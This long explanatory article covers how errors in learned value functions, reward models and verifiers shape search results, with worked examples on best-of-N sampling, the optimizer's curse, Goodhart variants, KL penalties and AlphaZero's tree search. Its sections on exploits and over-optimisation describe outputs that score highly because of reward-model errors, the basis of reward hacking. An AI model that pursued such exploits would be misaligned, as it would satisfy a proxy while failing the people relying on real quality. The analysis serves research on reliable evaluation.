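# How errors in learned value functions, reward models and verifiers shape what a search finds

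## What does it mean for a learned evaluator to guide a search?

In artificial intelligence, *search* means finding an answer by producing many possible answers and comparing them. A chess program looks at moves, the replies to those moves, and the replies to those replies. A language model solving a mathematics problem can write a hundred solutions, or write one solution step by step and compare several versions of each step before going on. There are soon too many possibilities for any computer to follow to the end, so the program needs a way to tell early, with little computation, which ones are worth pursuing. Many current systems use a neural network trained to predict how good a candidate is, and they concentrate their computation on the candidates with high predictions.

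A search guided by a learned evaluator has three parts. A *generator*, which may be a language model or simply the list of legal moves, proposes candidates. A *guide*, meaning any learned evaluator that steers the search, gives each candidate a score. A rule then determines how the search uses the scores. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of how language models learn from rewards, calls these parts the language model, reward model and learning strategy. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) treats the generator and guide as parts that can be improved independently, so a strong generator may well be paired with a weak guide.

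The guide stands in for *true quality*, which is what the search is meant to find: a won game, a valid proof, an answer that helps the person who asked. True quality is usually unknown or impractical to measure while the search runs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write r\* for the true reward and r̂ for the guide's estimate. The guide is wrong where the two differ. *Under-scoring* means rating a good candidate too low, and *over-scoring* means rating a bad one too high.

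### Kinds of guide

A *value function* scores an unfinished state by estimating how things will turn out from there. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program whose value function turns a board position into an expected result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. AlphaZero learned this function from the results of games it played against itself. The expected result depends on who plays on from the position. A promising approach that the generator usually bungles will therefore get a low value, which accurately predicts that generator's results but underrates the approach.

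A *reward model* scores a finished output. The usual training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, together with a person's judgement of which answer is better. In the standard method, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, the model's scores r₁ and r₂ imply that people prefer the first answer with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that each will be preferred half the time. If one leads by 2, it should be preferred about 88% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A high score from such a model therefore means that an answer ranks above others to the same prompt, but the answer may still be bad.

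A *verifier* judges whether a candidate is correct. Some verifiers are trained models. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained one on solutions that they labelled right or wrong by the final answer alone. They note that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, so their training data included flawed solutions labelled as right. Other verifiers are *exact checkers*, programs that apply a fixed rule, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) uses "verifier" only for a function that defines correctness by returning 0 or 1, and treats the reward model as a possibly noisy proxy for that function. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more loosely, letting a trained reward model or a second language model serve as the verifier.

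A *process reward model*, or PRM, scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label individual steps, trained a model to predict the labels, and multiplied the step probabilities to score the whole solution. (Ten steps at 0.95 each come to about 0.60.) *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a PRM, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which estimates the chance of still reaching the right answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that value models are sometimes called PRMs in the literature too. The two kinds of model can score the same step differently. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a correct step that only restates the problem and so may bring the solution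 no closer to its end.

### What the scores decide, and what can be undone

The simplest use of a score is to choose among finished candidates. In *best-of-N sampling*, the generator writes N complete answers independently and the program returns the one with the highest score. Mistakes are easiest to undo here because all N answers still exist after scoring, so a better guide or a person can choose again from the same set, provided this happens before anyone acts on the first choice.

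A score can also determine which unfinished candidates the search continues. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes *tree search* as keeping a tree whose nodes are partial answers and whose edges each add a step. Beam search, a common version, extends a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial answers and drops the others. Dropping a partial answer, called *pruning*, also rules out every answer that would have followed from it. If a good line of reasoning is pruned at step two because the guide scored it too low, the generator never finishes it, so there is no full answer to rescore later. Scoring a partial answer too high does less lasting damage. The search wastes effort on it, but later steps may expose the fault and lower the score, and the search can then recover if a better candidate has survived.

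Some search procedures reduce or avoid the risk of discarding a good option because of a low score. According to Silver and colleagues, the alpha-beta method of traditional chess programs cuts a branch only when another branch provably dominates it. That proof assumes the evaluations at the ends of the branches are correct. AlphaZero mostly gives low-scoring moves fewer visits, which leaves them some chance of recovery. Fadeeva and colleagues accept each proposed step with a probability that rises with its score, so low-scoring steps are sometimes accepted.

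Finally, scores can change the generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces answers, the guide scores them, and an update to the generator's parameters makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The guide's errors therefore outlast the search in which they occurred and carry over to problems the guide has never scored. Replacing the guide does not undo these changes to the generator, so developers have to train it further or return to a saved copy. Under-scoring is especially hard to correct. If a good kind of answer keeps receiving low scores, the generator produces it less and less often, until even a corrected guide has hardly any examples to reward.

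Many systems combine these uses. AlphaZero, for example, steers its search with its network's scores, then trains the network on the results of the search.

### Both errors in one small tree

Suppose a search starts at a point with two branches, A and B, and each branch leads to three finished answers, called leaves. All the numbers below are invented. A branch is worth as much as its best leaf, which is worth 0.6 in A and 0.9 in B.

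| Branch | Guide's score for the branch | Leaf | True quality | Guide's score for the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | A1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| | | A2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| | | A3 | 0.1 | **0.95** |
| B | **0.3** | B1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| | | B2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| | | B3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The guide makes two mistakes, in bold. It under-scores branch B and it over-scores leaf A3.

If the guide makes only the mistake about B and scores A3 correctly at 0.1, a search that continues only the higher-scoring branch drops B, scores the leaves of A and returns A1, whose true quality is 0.6. The guide would have scored B1 correctly at 0.9, but the search never reaches it. No one could detect the mistake from the result alone, because A1's score is accurate and A1 is the best leaf the search examined.

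If the only mistake is about A3, and the search keeps both branches and scores all six leaves, it returns A3. B1 scores 0.9, but A3 scores 0.95 even though its true quality is 0.1.

The two mistakes also need different remedies. Keeping both branches open prevents the first mistake, which loses B1, but not the second. A reliable check on the winning leaf would reject A3, but if the search has already pruned B, the best remaining answer is A1.

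A leaf like A3 is an *exploit*, a candidate that scores highly because of an error in the guide rather than its own quality. A single exploit may be due to chance. If the guide's errors on a whole class of candidates all go in the same direction, the guide has a *blind spot*, and sampling more candidates from that class will not average out the errors.

### Coverage

Even a perfect guide can choose only among what the generator produces. *Coverage* is how likely the generator is to produce good candidates. Researchers usually measure it as the share of problems that at least one sample solves, as in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). If a single sample is right with probability p, then n independent samples include a right one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1000, a thousand samples give a 63% chance. For p = 0, no number of samples is enough, so *When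 More Sampling Hurts* (2026) puts the limit of coverage at 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the fraction of problems that the model never solves.

High coverage only means that a right answer is somewhere in the pile. The guide still has to find it, and rare good answers make that harder. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by a coefficient C, the average ratio between how often an ideal generator would give an answer and how often the actual one does. If the ideal is always to give one particular answer, and the actual generator gives it once in a thousand tries, C is 1000; a larger C means worse coverage. They prove that for any selection method there are cases in which the result falls short of the ideal by at least

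¼ · √(C · ε²),

where ε² is the guide's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary output. With C = 1000 and a typical error ε of 0.01, the shortfall is about 0.08, eight times the typical error. The good answers hardly figure in that ordinary output, so a guide can be badly wrong about them and still have a low average error.

Guiding unfinished candidates is attractive largely because it can reach answers that the generator would rarely write in one attempt. If a solution has ten steps and the generator gets each step right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries, and at least one of five attempts succeeds about 0.5% of the time. If a perfect guide instead chooses among five proposals at every step, the chance of success rises to about 73%, and the generator still writes only fifty steps. This figure assumes that the guide always picks a correct step when one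 is available. According to Fadeeva and colleagues, scoring only complete solutions fails when the generator rarely writes a good one, while guiding the steps fails when the guide is too noisy for hard pruning.

### Search pressure and KL divergence

*Search pressure* is how strongly a procedure favours high scores. It rises with more samples, more visits to high-scoring moves, or longer training against the guide. Fadeeva and colleagues set it explicitly by multiplying the generator's probability for a solution by the guide's score raised to a power α. At α = 0 the guide has no influence. If two solutions with equal probability under the generator score 0.9 and 0.6, the first is 1.5 times as likely to be produced at α = 1 and about 58 times as likely at α = 10.

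Suppose a search ignores the branches of the small tree, draws some of its six leaves at random without repeats, and returns the one with the highest score. Drawing more leaves applies more pressure. The average true quality of the returned leaf is 0.42 with one leaf drawn, 0.47 with two, 0.43 with three, and 0.1 with all six, because the draw then always includes A3, which has the highest score. The average score rises throughout, from 0.56 to 0.95. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which more pressure raises the score and lowers true quality, and here it begins with the third leaf.

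To compare procedures as different as sampling and training, researchers often ask how far each has moved the system's output away from what the generator would have produced by itself. *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures this. For a new distribution P and an original distribution Q over answers y, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)].

To calculate the KL divergence of the new system from the original, we take answers from the new system, find how many times more likely each has become, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the output concentrates on answers that used to be rare. Training often includes a penalty of this kind. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective for learning from human feedback as the average score minus β times the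 KL divergence from the starting model. A larger β keeps the generator closer to that model.

In the tree, drawing two leaves and keeping the higher-scoring one gives a divergence of 0.30 from a random pick, using natural logarithms. Scoring all six leaves always returns A3 and gives a divergence of 1.79. A procedure that always returned B1, the best leaf, would also give 1.79, because the measure does not depend on which answers are good.

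## Why does choosing the highest score also choose the largest errors?

Even if a guide's score for each candidate is right on average, its score for the winner can be too high on average, because a candidate is more likely to win when the guide happens to over-score it.

The proof is short. Write each candidate's score as

s = q + e,

where q is true quality and e is the guide's error, which averages zero for every candidate. Let B be the truly best candidate and W the one with the highest score. W's score is at least as high as B's, because W won. B's average score equals B's true quality, and B's true quality is at least as high as W's. So W's average score is at least as high as W's average quality, and it is strictly higher unless B wins every time. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the errors, or about whether one candidate's error is related to another's.

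Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect in decision analysis. In their simplest example, an analyst compares three projects that are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst expects 0.85 from a project worth zero. With thirty such projects, the highest estimate would average about 2.0. The analyst is disappointed but could not have chosen better, since the other projects are worth zero too.

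The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, recalculated the example with the three true values spaced apart. At a spacing of one standard deviation, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time. At a spacing of three, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best project 98% of the time. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

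Over-scoring can decide the outcome even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a system that adopts a proposed change if it scores higher than the current version. Suppose the change really lowers performance by 1 point and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1. The change passes only if the error exceeds 1, which happens about 16% of the time, and in those cases the error averages 1.53. When the system adopts the change, it therefore measures an average gain of 0.53 points despite the true loss of 1.

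### Inflated values in Q-learning

The same bias arises while value functions are being learned. *Q-learning*, a widely used method of reinforcement learning, estimates a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s: the total future reward after taking a and acting as well as possible from then on. When the program takes a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it moves its estimate towards

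r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The maximum favours whichever action has the luckiest error. The inflated result then becomes the target for an earlier state, so the error travels backwards from state to state.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large the inflation can be. If n actions are equally good, and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −ε and ε, one update overstates the target on average by

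γ · ε · (n − 1)/(n + 1).

With five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the overstatement is 0.06. It disappears if the errors are too small for the second-best action ever to score higher than the best. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the overstatement to be near its maximum in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and near zero in games, where few moves are good.

An inflation of 0.06 can be larger than the differences that the program must detect. Each extra step from the goal multiplies the correct value by γ, so neighbouring states far from the goal have almost the same value. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that, for a path of sixty steps with five actions per state and a final reward of 1, learning should be expected to fail unless ε is below about 0.0094. In their tests with a simulated robot, one network design often learned values that were at least 10 too high, although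 no true value could exceed 1.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) describes a test on roulette. A program could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away, which pays $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67.

Van Hasselt's remedy, the *double estimator*, splits the experience into two sets and makes an estimate from each. Estimate A chooses the action and estimate B supplies its value. A's errors affect which action is chosen, but they are independent of B's errors, so B's value for that action is right on average. That value still tends to underestimate what the best action is worth, because A sometimes chooses a worse one. In roulette, the double version came close to the true values much sooner than Q-learning did. In a small maze it earned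 higher rewards than Q-learning, although after 10,000 steps its value for the starting position was hardly more accurate.

When the candidates are a language model's answers, the equivalent is to choose the winner with one guide and score it with a second. This avoids overestimating the winner only if the two guides make different mistakes, and it doesn't change which answer is chosen. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) found substantial overestimation in DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari games, and adapted the remedy to it. Their version takes its second estimate from an older copy of the same network, which has many of the same errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as partial.

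### When half of the winning score is error

Selection can still raise expected quality despite the bias. Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of its true quality and an error, and that the two are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they have the same distribution, each accounts for half of a high score on average, so a candidate with a score of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5.

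In best-of-N sampling with 100 candidates, the scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The winning score therefore averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5, and half of that, about 1.8, is quality. With a perfect guide, the winner's quality would average 2.5.

If error and quality have different spreads, the share of the winning score that is quality becomes

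Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)).

Doubling the standard deviation of the error reduces this share to a fifth. The winner of 100 then has an average score of 5.6, which is higher than with the more accurate guide, but an average quality of only 1.1.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards its prior expectation before comparing them. If all the scores are equally noisy, this changes the estimates but not their order. If some scores are noisier than others, it can change which candidate wins. For example, suppose the true values have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of 3 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 0.75, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1, so the second candidate is the better choice.

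Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this kind of shortfall *regressional Goodhart*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

Selection can still help despite the shortfall. In the example with equal spreads, the winner's expected quality rises from 1.1 with ten candidates to 1.8 with a hundred and 2.3 with a thousand. As long as the error is independent of quality, choosing the highest score can't do worse on average than choosing at random, because a better candidate is at least as likely to win as a worse one. Selection can do worse than a random choice only if the large errors fall on bad candidates in particular.

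### A rare exploit

We can now add one flaw to the guide. Each sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an exploit with a score of 10 and a true quality of −5, and all other samples are as before. An ordinary score would have to be seven standard deviations above the mean to reach 10, so if there is an exploit among the N candidates, the search practically always chooses it.

The chance that N samples include at least one exploit is 1 − 0.999ᴺ. For N = 100 this is 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of cases the winner is an ordinary candidate with an expected quality of 1.77. The expected quality overall is therefore

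0.905 × 1.77 + 0.095 × (−5) ≈ 1.13.

The same steps give the other rows:

| Candidates (N) | Chance of an exploit | Expected quality of an ordinary winner | Expected quality overall | Expected score overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.09 | 1.03 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 1.44 | 1.25 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.13 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 2.29 | −2.3 | 8.0 |

Expected quality peaks at about 1.27, with a little over 40 candidates. At that point, one more sample improves an ordinary winner by about 0.0065 on average, but it also raises the chance of an exploit by about 0.1 percentage points. An exploit lowers quality from about 1.5 to −5, so the expected loss is also 0.001 × 6.5 = 0.0065. After the peak, the gain from each additional sample keeps shrinking, while the loss from an exploit doesn't. If exploits were ten times rarer, the peak would come at about 300 candidates.

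The score doesn't reveal the exploits, since it rises all the way down the table. Ordinary testing may miss them too, because a sample of 100 random outputs has a 90% chance of containing none, and they lower the average quality of unselected output by only about 0.005.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this second case *extremal Goodhart*. Selection moves into a region where the relation between score and quality seen in ordinary candidates no longer holds.

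### Heavy-tailed error

The exploit in this example was a single lump added to a bell curve. A similar problem can arise from a smooth distribution if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws, such as one where this chance falls like 1/x³, are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

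If quality and error are both standard normal, a candidate with a score of 20 is far more likely to have a quality of 10 and an error of 10 than a quality of 0 and an error of 20, because under a normal distribution one huge deviation is much less likely than two moderate ones. If the error instead follows the power law, its density at 20 is only 16 times lower than at 10, whereas the density of quality is about 5 × 10²¹ times lower at 10 than at 0. The score of 20 is then almost certainly due to the error and gives almost no information about quality.

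El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several such cases for quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and error independent of it. With exponential error, expected quality rises to a plateau as selection becomes stricter. With power-law error, it rises, then falls sharply, and ends at 0.5, the average without selection. They estimate that with such error, keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive even when the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal.

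Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for selecting candidates whose scores exceed a threshold. Suppose error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above), and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then, as the threshold rises, the expected quality of the selected candidates returns to the average over all candidates. If error instead has a tail lighter than every exponential, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

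Their main result concerns training with a penalty on KL divergence. They show that if the scores of the starting model's outputs are heavy-tailed, some other model has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. The construction shifts a little probability to outputs with enormous scores. Take scores whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1:

- Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% lifts the average score by about 15. The KL divergence is 0.15.
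- Raising the chance of a score above 100,000 to 0.01% lifts the average by about the same amount, with a KL divergence of only 0.0024.

Shifting further into the tail gives the same gain at a lower KL divergence. But with an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ, the same two shifts would each raise the average by about 10 at a KL divergence of about 10, so shifting further would not reduce the divergence.

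If true quality is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can barely change its average. The new model then has a huge score but is no better than the old one, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". This part of the argument doesn't require error to be independent of quality, but it shows only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that score and divergence may well grow together, in which case quality could still improve.

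Best-of-N sampling is less exposed to this failure because it can make an answer at most N times as likely, whereas the first shift above multiplied a probability by ten million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the score under best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N, and concludes that the severe form of the failure does not occur in that case.

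A bounded reward also rules out the construction, because no output can then have an enormous score. But squashing the scores into a fixed range doesn't change which candidate best-of-N picks, because the candidates stay in the same order.

### How far real reward models fit the assumptions

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random tokens were too.

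Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the paper also used an optimisation method to find token sequences with unusually high scores. The best sequence was of little use as an exploit, because a model that produced it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average score, at a KL divergence of about 13.

These results suggest light tails, but they come from two fairly small models, and the optimisation covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The results also describe the tail of the score, whereas the theorems about threshold selection concern the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely but not impossible.

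The assumption that errors are independent of quality seems less likely to hold than the assumption that they are light-tailed. In earlier experiments at OpenAI, true quality fell under strong optimisation against small reward models, which shouldn't happen if both assumptions hold. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there probably depended on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

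More selection can stop improving quality even when errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal. The guide scores answers perfectly if their quality is above 1 or below −1, and makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the rest. Very high scores then come almost entirely from answers with quality between −1 and 1, because a large positive error on one of these is much more common than an answer good enough to earn the same score without error. The paper states that the winner's expected quality tends to 0, but it should tend to 1, because answers with quality near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given high score. With either limit, more selection soon stops helping.

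If quality and error are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of the two is also normal, dependence has a milder effect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that expected quality then grows in proportion to the score threshold, as long as quality varies more than error does. The constant of proportionality is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a and b are the variances of quality and error and c is their covariance. When a = b, the constant is one half whatever the covariance, so the equal split in the earlier example doesn't depend on independence. The constant can be negative if a guide's errors vary more than quality and are strongly negatively correlated with it, but then expected quality falls from the start as the threshold rises. Expected quality therefore can't first rise and then fall when quality and error are jointly normal.

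Outside it, expected quality can fall without limit as selection becomes stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, because the errors have heavier tails for worse candidates. The rare exploit worked on the same principle, since its largest error was on a very bad answer.

A reversal doesn't need heavy tails either. Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. They show that incorrect answers with normally distributed scores can win that contest despite a lower average, if their scores vary enough. To take invented numbers, suppose correct answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation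 of 1, and incorrect answers an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2:

| Score | Correct answers above it | Incorrect answers above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 2.3% |

If the generator produces correct and incorrect answers equally often, an answer that scores above 1 is more likely to be correct, but among answers that score above 4, incorrect ones outnumber correct ones by about 17 to 1. Yano and Ishibashi report that tests with real reward-model scores agree with their theory.

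The balance can also differ between prompts, so *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the upper tail of the scores separately for each prompt. It uses "heavy tail" in a different sense from the one above. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, and a heavy tail means that many answers score close to the maximum.

The shape of the score distribution alone can't show whether the top candidates are excellent answers or exploits. *Whether or Where?* (2026) compares each candidate's rank by score with its true quality, which requires labelled outcomes. A random sample will include few of the highest-scoring candidates, so they have to be labelled deliberately.

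## How do AlphaZero's networks decide which moves are examined?

The winner's curse affects candidates that a search has already scored. AlphaZero scores only a tiny fraction of the possible positions in a game, and its guide also determines which ones. The search can therefore miss a good move either because the guide scores the resulting position too low or because the search uses up its budget on other moves and never scores that position.

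AlphaZero guides its search with a neural network that takes a board position and produces two outputs, usually known as the *policy network* and the *value network*. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, called its *prior*. The value network estimates the result of the game.

### One simulation

AlphaZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree with the current position at the root and enlarges it through many *simulations*, each with four stages.

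The first stage is selection. Silver and colleagues describe the rule in words, and Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, give the formula. Starting at the root, the program follows the move a in each position s with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N / (1 + n).

Here Q(s, a) is the average of all evaluations so far after playing a, and P(s, a) is the prior. The count n is the number of earlier visits to a, and N is the total for all moves from s. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, the exploration bonus. A move's bonus grows while the search visits other moves and shrinks when the search visits that move.

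The path ends at a position that is not yet in the tree. In the second stage, expansion, the program adds this position and stores the priors of its legal moves. In the third, evaluation, the value network scores the position once. If the game has ended at that position, the program uses the exact result instead.

In the last stage, backup, the program carries the score back to the root and includes it in the average Q of every move along the path. The sign flips at each level, because a good position for one player is bad for the other. If a move has had three visits with an average of 0.2, and the new score from that player's side is −0.4, the average falls to 0.05.

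In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits at the root. A single evaluation that is too high is not enough to get a move chosen, because it leads the search to visit that move more, and the further visits correct its average value.

Concentrating the search in this way usually helps. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero defeated the chess program Stockfish even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, while searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

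### How the search trains the networks

In AlphaZero's training games against itself, the search chooses the moves for both sides. For each position, the shares of visits at the root become the target for the policy network. If 100 simulations give three moves 80, 15 and 5 visits, the targets are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The target for the value network is the final result z of that game, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the network to reduce

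(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a),

where v is the predicted result, p(a) the prior of move a and π(a) its share of the visits. (There is also a small penalty on large network weights.) The first term pulls v towards the average result, and the second pulls the priors towards the visit shares.

This loop can correct a mistaken prior. If a move with a prior of 0.05 leads to good evaluations and collects 80% of the visits, training raises its prior. But a move with no visits has a target of 0, so training lowers its prior further, and the next search will take longer to reach it.

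The value targets depend on how well both sides play the rest of the game, so a position that the player could have won gets the label −1 if that player later blunders and loses. Zhou and Riis point out that such labels are especially common early in training, when both sides still play badly.

### How a low prior starves a move

Suppose a position has only two moves, and c = 1.5. The favourite has a prior of 0.95 and a value of 0.6. The other move has a prior of 0.05, no visits yet, and an initial value of 0. After N simulations, all spent on the favourite, the untried move scores

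1.5 × 0.05 × √N = 0.075 · √N,

and the favourite scores 0.6 plus its own bonus, which has become small. At N = 64 the untried move has 0.60 and the favourite 0.78. At N = 99 the untried move leads by 0.746 to 0.742, so it gets its first visit after about 100 simulations. With a prior of 0.01 the wait is about 1,800 simulations, and with a prior of 0.001 it is about 160,000.

Leaving out the favourite's bonus, the wait is roughly

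N ≈ (gap in value / (c · P))².

A prior ten times lower therefore means a wait about a hundred times longer.

The first visit to a move produces only one evaluation. If the value network gives the new position 0.9, the search returns to it immediately. If the network gives it −0.5, the search doesn't return to a move with a prior of 0.05 until about simulation 930.

Delays also multiply along a line of play. Suppose the move is strong because of an unlikely follow-up, which the search tries only after visiting the position after the move a hundred times. If the move's value stays at 0 until then, the search needs about 640,000 simulations at the root to reach those hundred visits.

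The example simplifies the real algorithm by holding c constant and starting untried moves at 0. In the version that Zhou and Riis use, c starts at 0.25 and grows with the number of visits, so the search first tries the move with a prior of 0.05 after about 1,400 simulations and the one with 0.001 after about 93,000. If untried moves start at −1 instead of 0, the wait of 100 simulations becomes about 490. If they start at +1, the search tries each of them almost immediately. The search also soon tries an untried move that starts at 0 if the favourite's value drops well below 0.

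### Eventual exploration and real budgets

In principle, a search that never stopped would eventually try every legal move in every position it reached. The policy network gives each legal move a prior above 0, and the bonus of an unvisited move grows without limit as N grows.

Real searches have limited time, so they may never visit a move with a low prior. In the matches in Silver and colleagues' first AlphaZero paper, the program had one minute per move and examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, or about 4.8 million per move. With the settings of the worked example, a search of that length would not visit a move with a prior below about 0.0002. In a search of 800 simulations, the limit is about 0.015.

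During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root so that unlikely moves get an occasional test. The program replaces each prior P with

(1 − ε) · P + ε · η,

where ε sets the amount of noise (0.25 in Zhou and Riis's version) and η is the move's random share. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, which here gives most of the noise to a few moves and very little to the rest. With chess's usual noise setting and 30 legal moves, a particular move receives at least a fifth of the noise in about one search in forty. This lifts a prior of 0.001 to at least 0.05, and so cuts the wait in the example from 160,000 simulations to about 100.

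The noise affects only the moves at the root, so it can help an unlikely move further down the tree only if a training game reaches the position where that move is available. Developers also switch the noise off when the program plays competitively. Even when the noise gets a move tested, the move collects few visits and its training target stays low if the value network underestimates the resulting position.

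### Policy errors that the search corrects

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. Zhou and Riis gave it a pawn ending constructed to require the same reasoning as a small game of Nim. The policy network assigned a prior of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But the value network estimated White's chance of winning at 18.4% after the losing move and 90.3% after the winning one, so the search switched to the winning move within a few simulations.

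In another position, White could force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen. Leela's policy network gave the sacrifice a prior of 16% and a knight move 61%. The search turned to the sacrifice after 11 positions and found the mate after 15. AlphaZero's policy network made a similar error in a position that Zhou and Riis take from a published analysis. It ranked the best move fourth, with a prior of 10%, but after 64 simulations that move had the highest value.

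These positions are hand-picked, so they don't show how often the search makes such corrections. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives figures for thousands of puzzles, using a 15-layer Leela network. It applies a technique called the *logit lens*, which shows what move the network would choose if the layers after a given point contributed nothing. In many puzzles, which the paper calls *forgotten puzzles*, the solution ranked first at an inner layer but another move ranked first in the final output.

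They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and compared them with 23,601 that the network solved. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only forgotten puzzles in which the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. They also found signs that the network had worked out the line in advance. When they cut a single internal connection that carries information from the third move of the line back to the first in one mate-in-two puzzle, the probability of the correct first move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

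About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the last layers apply a preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. To test this, they shifted the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

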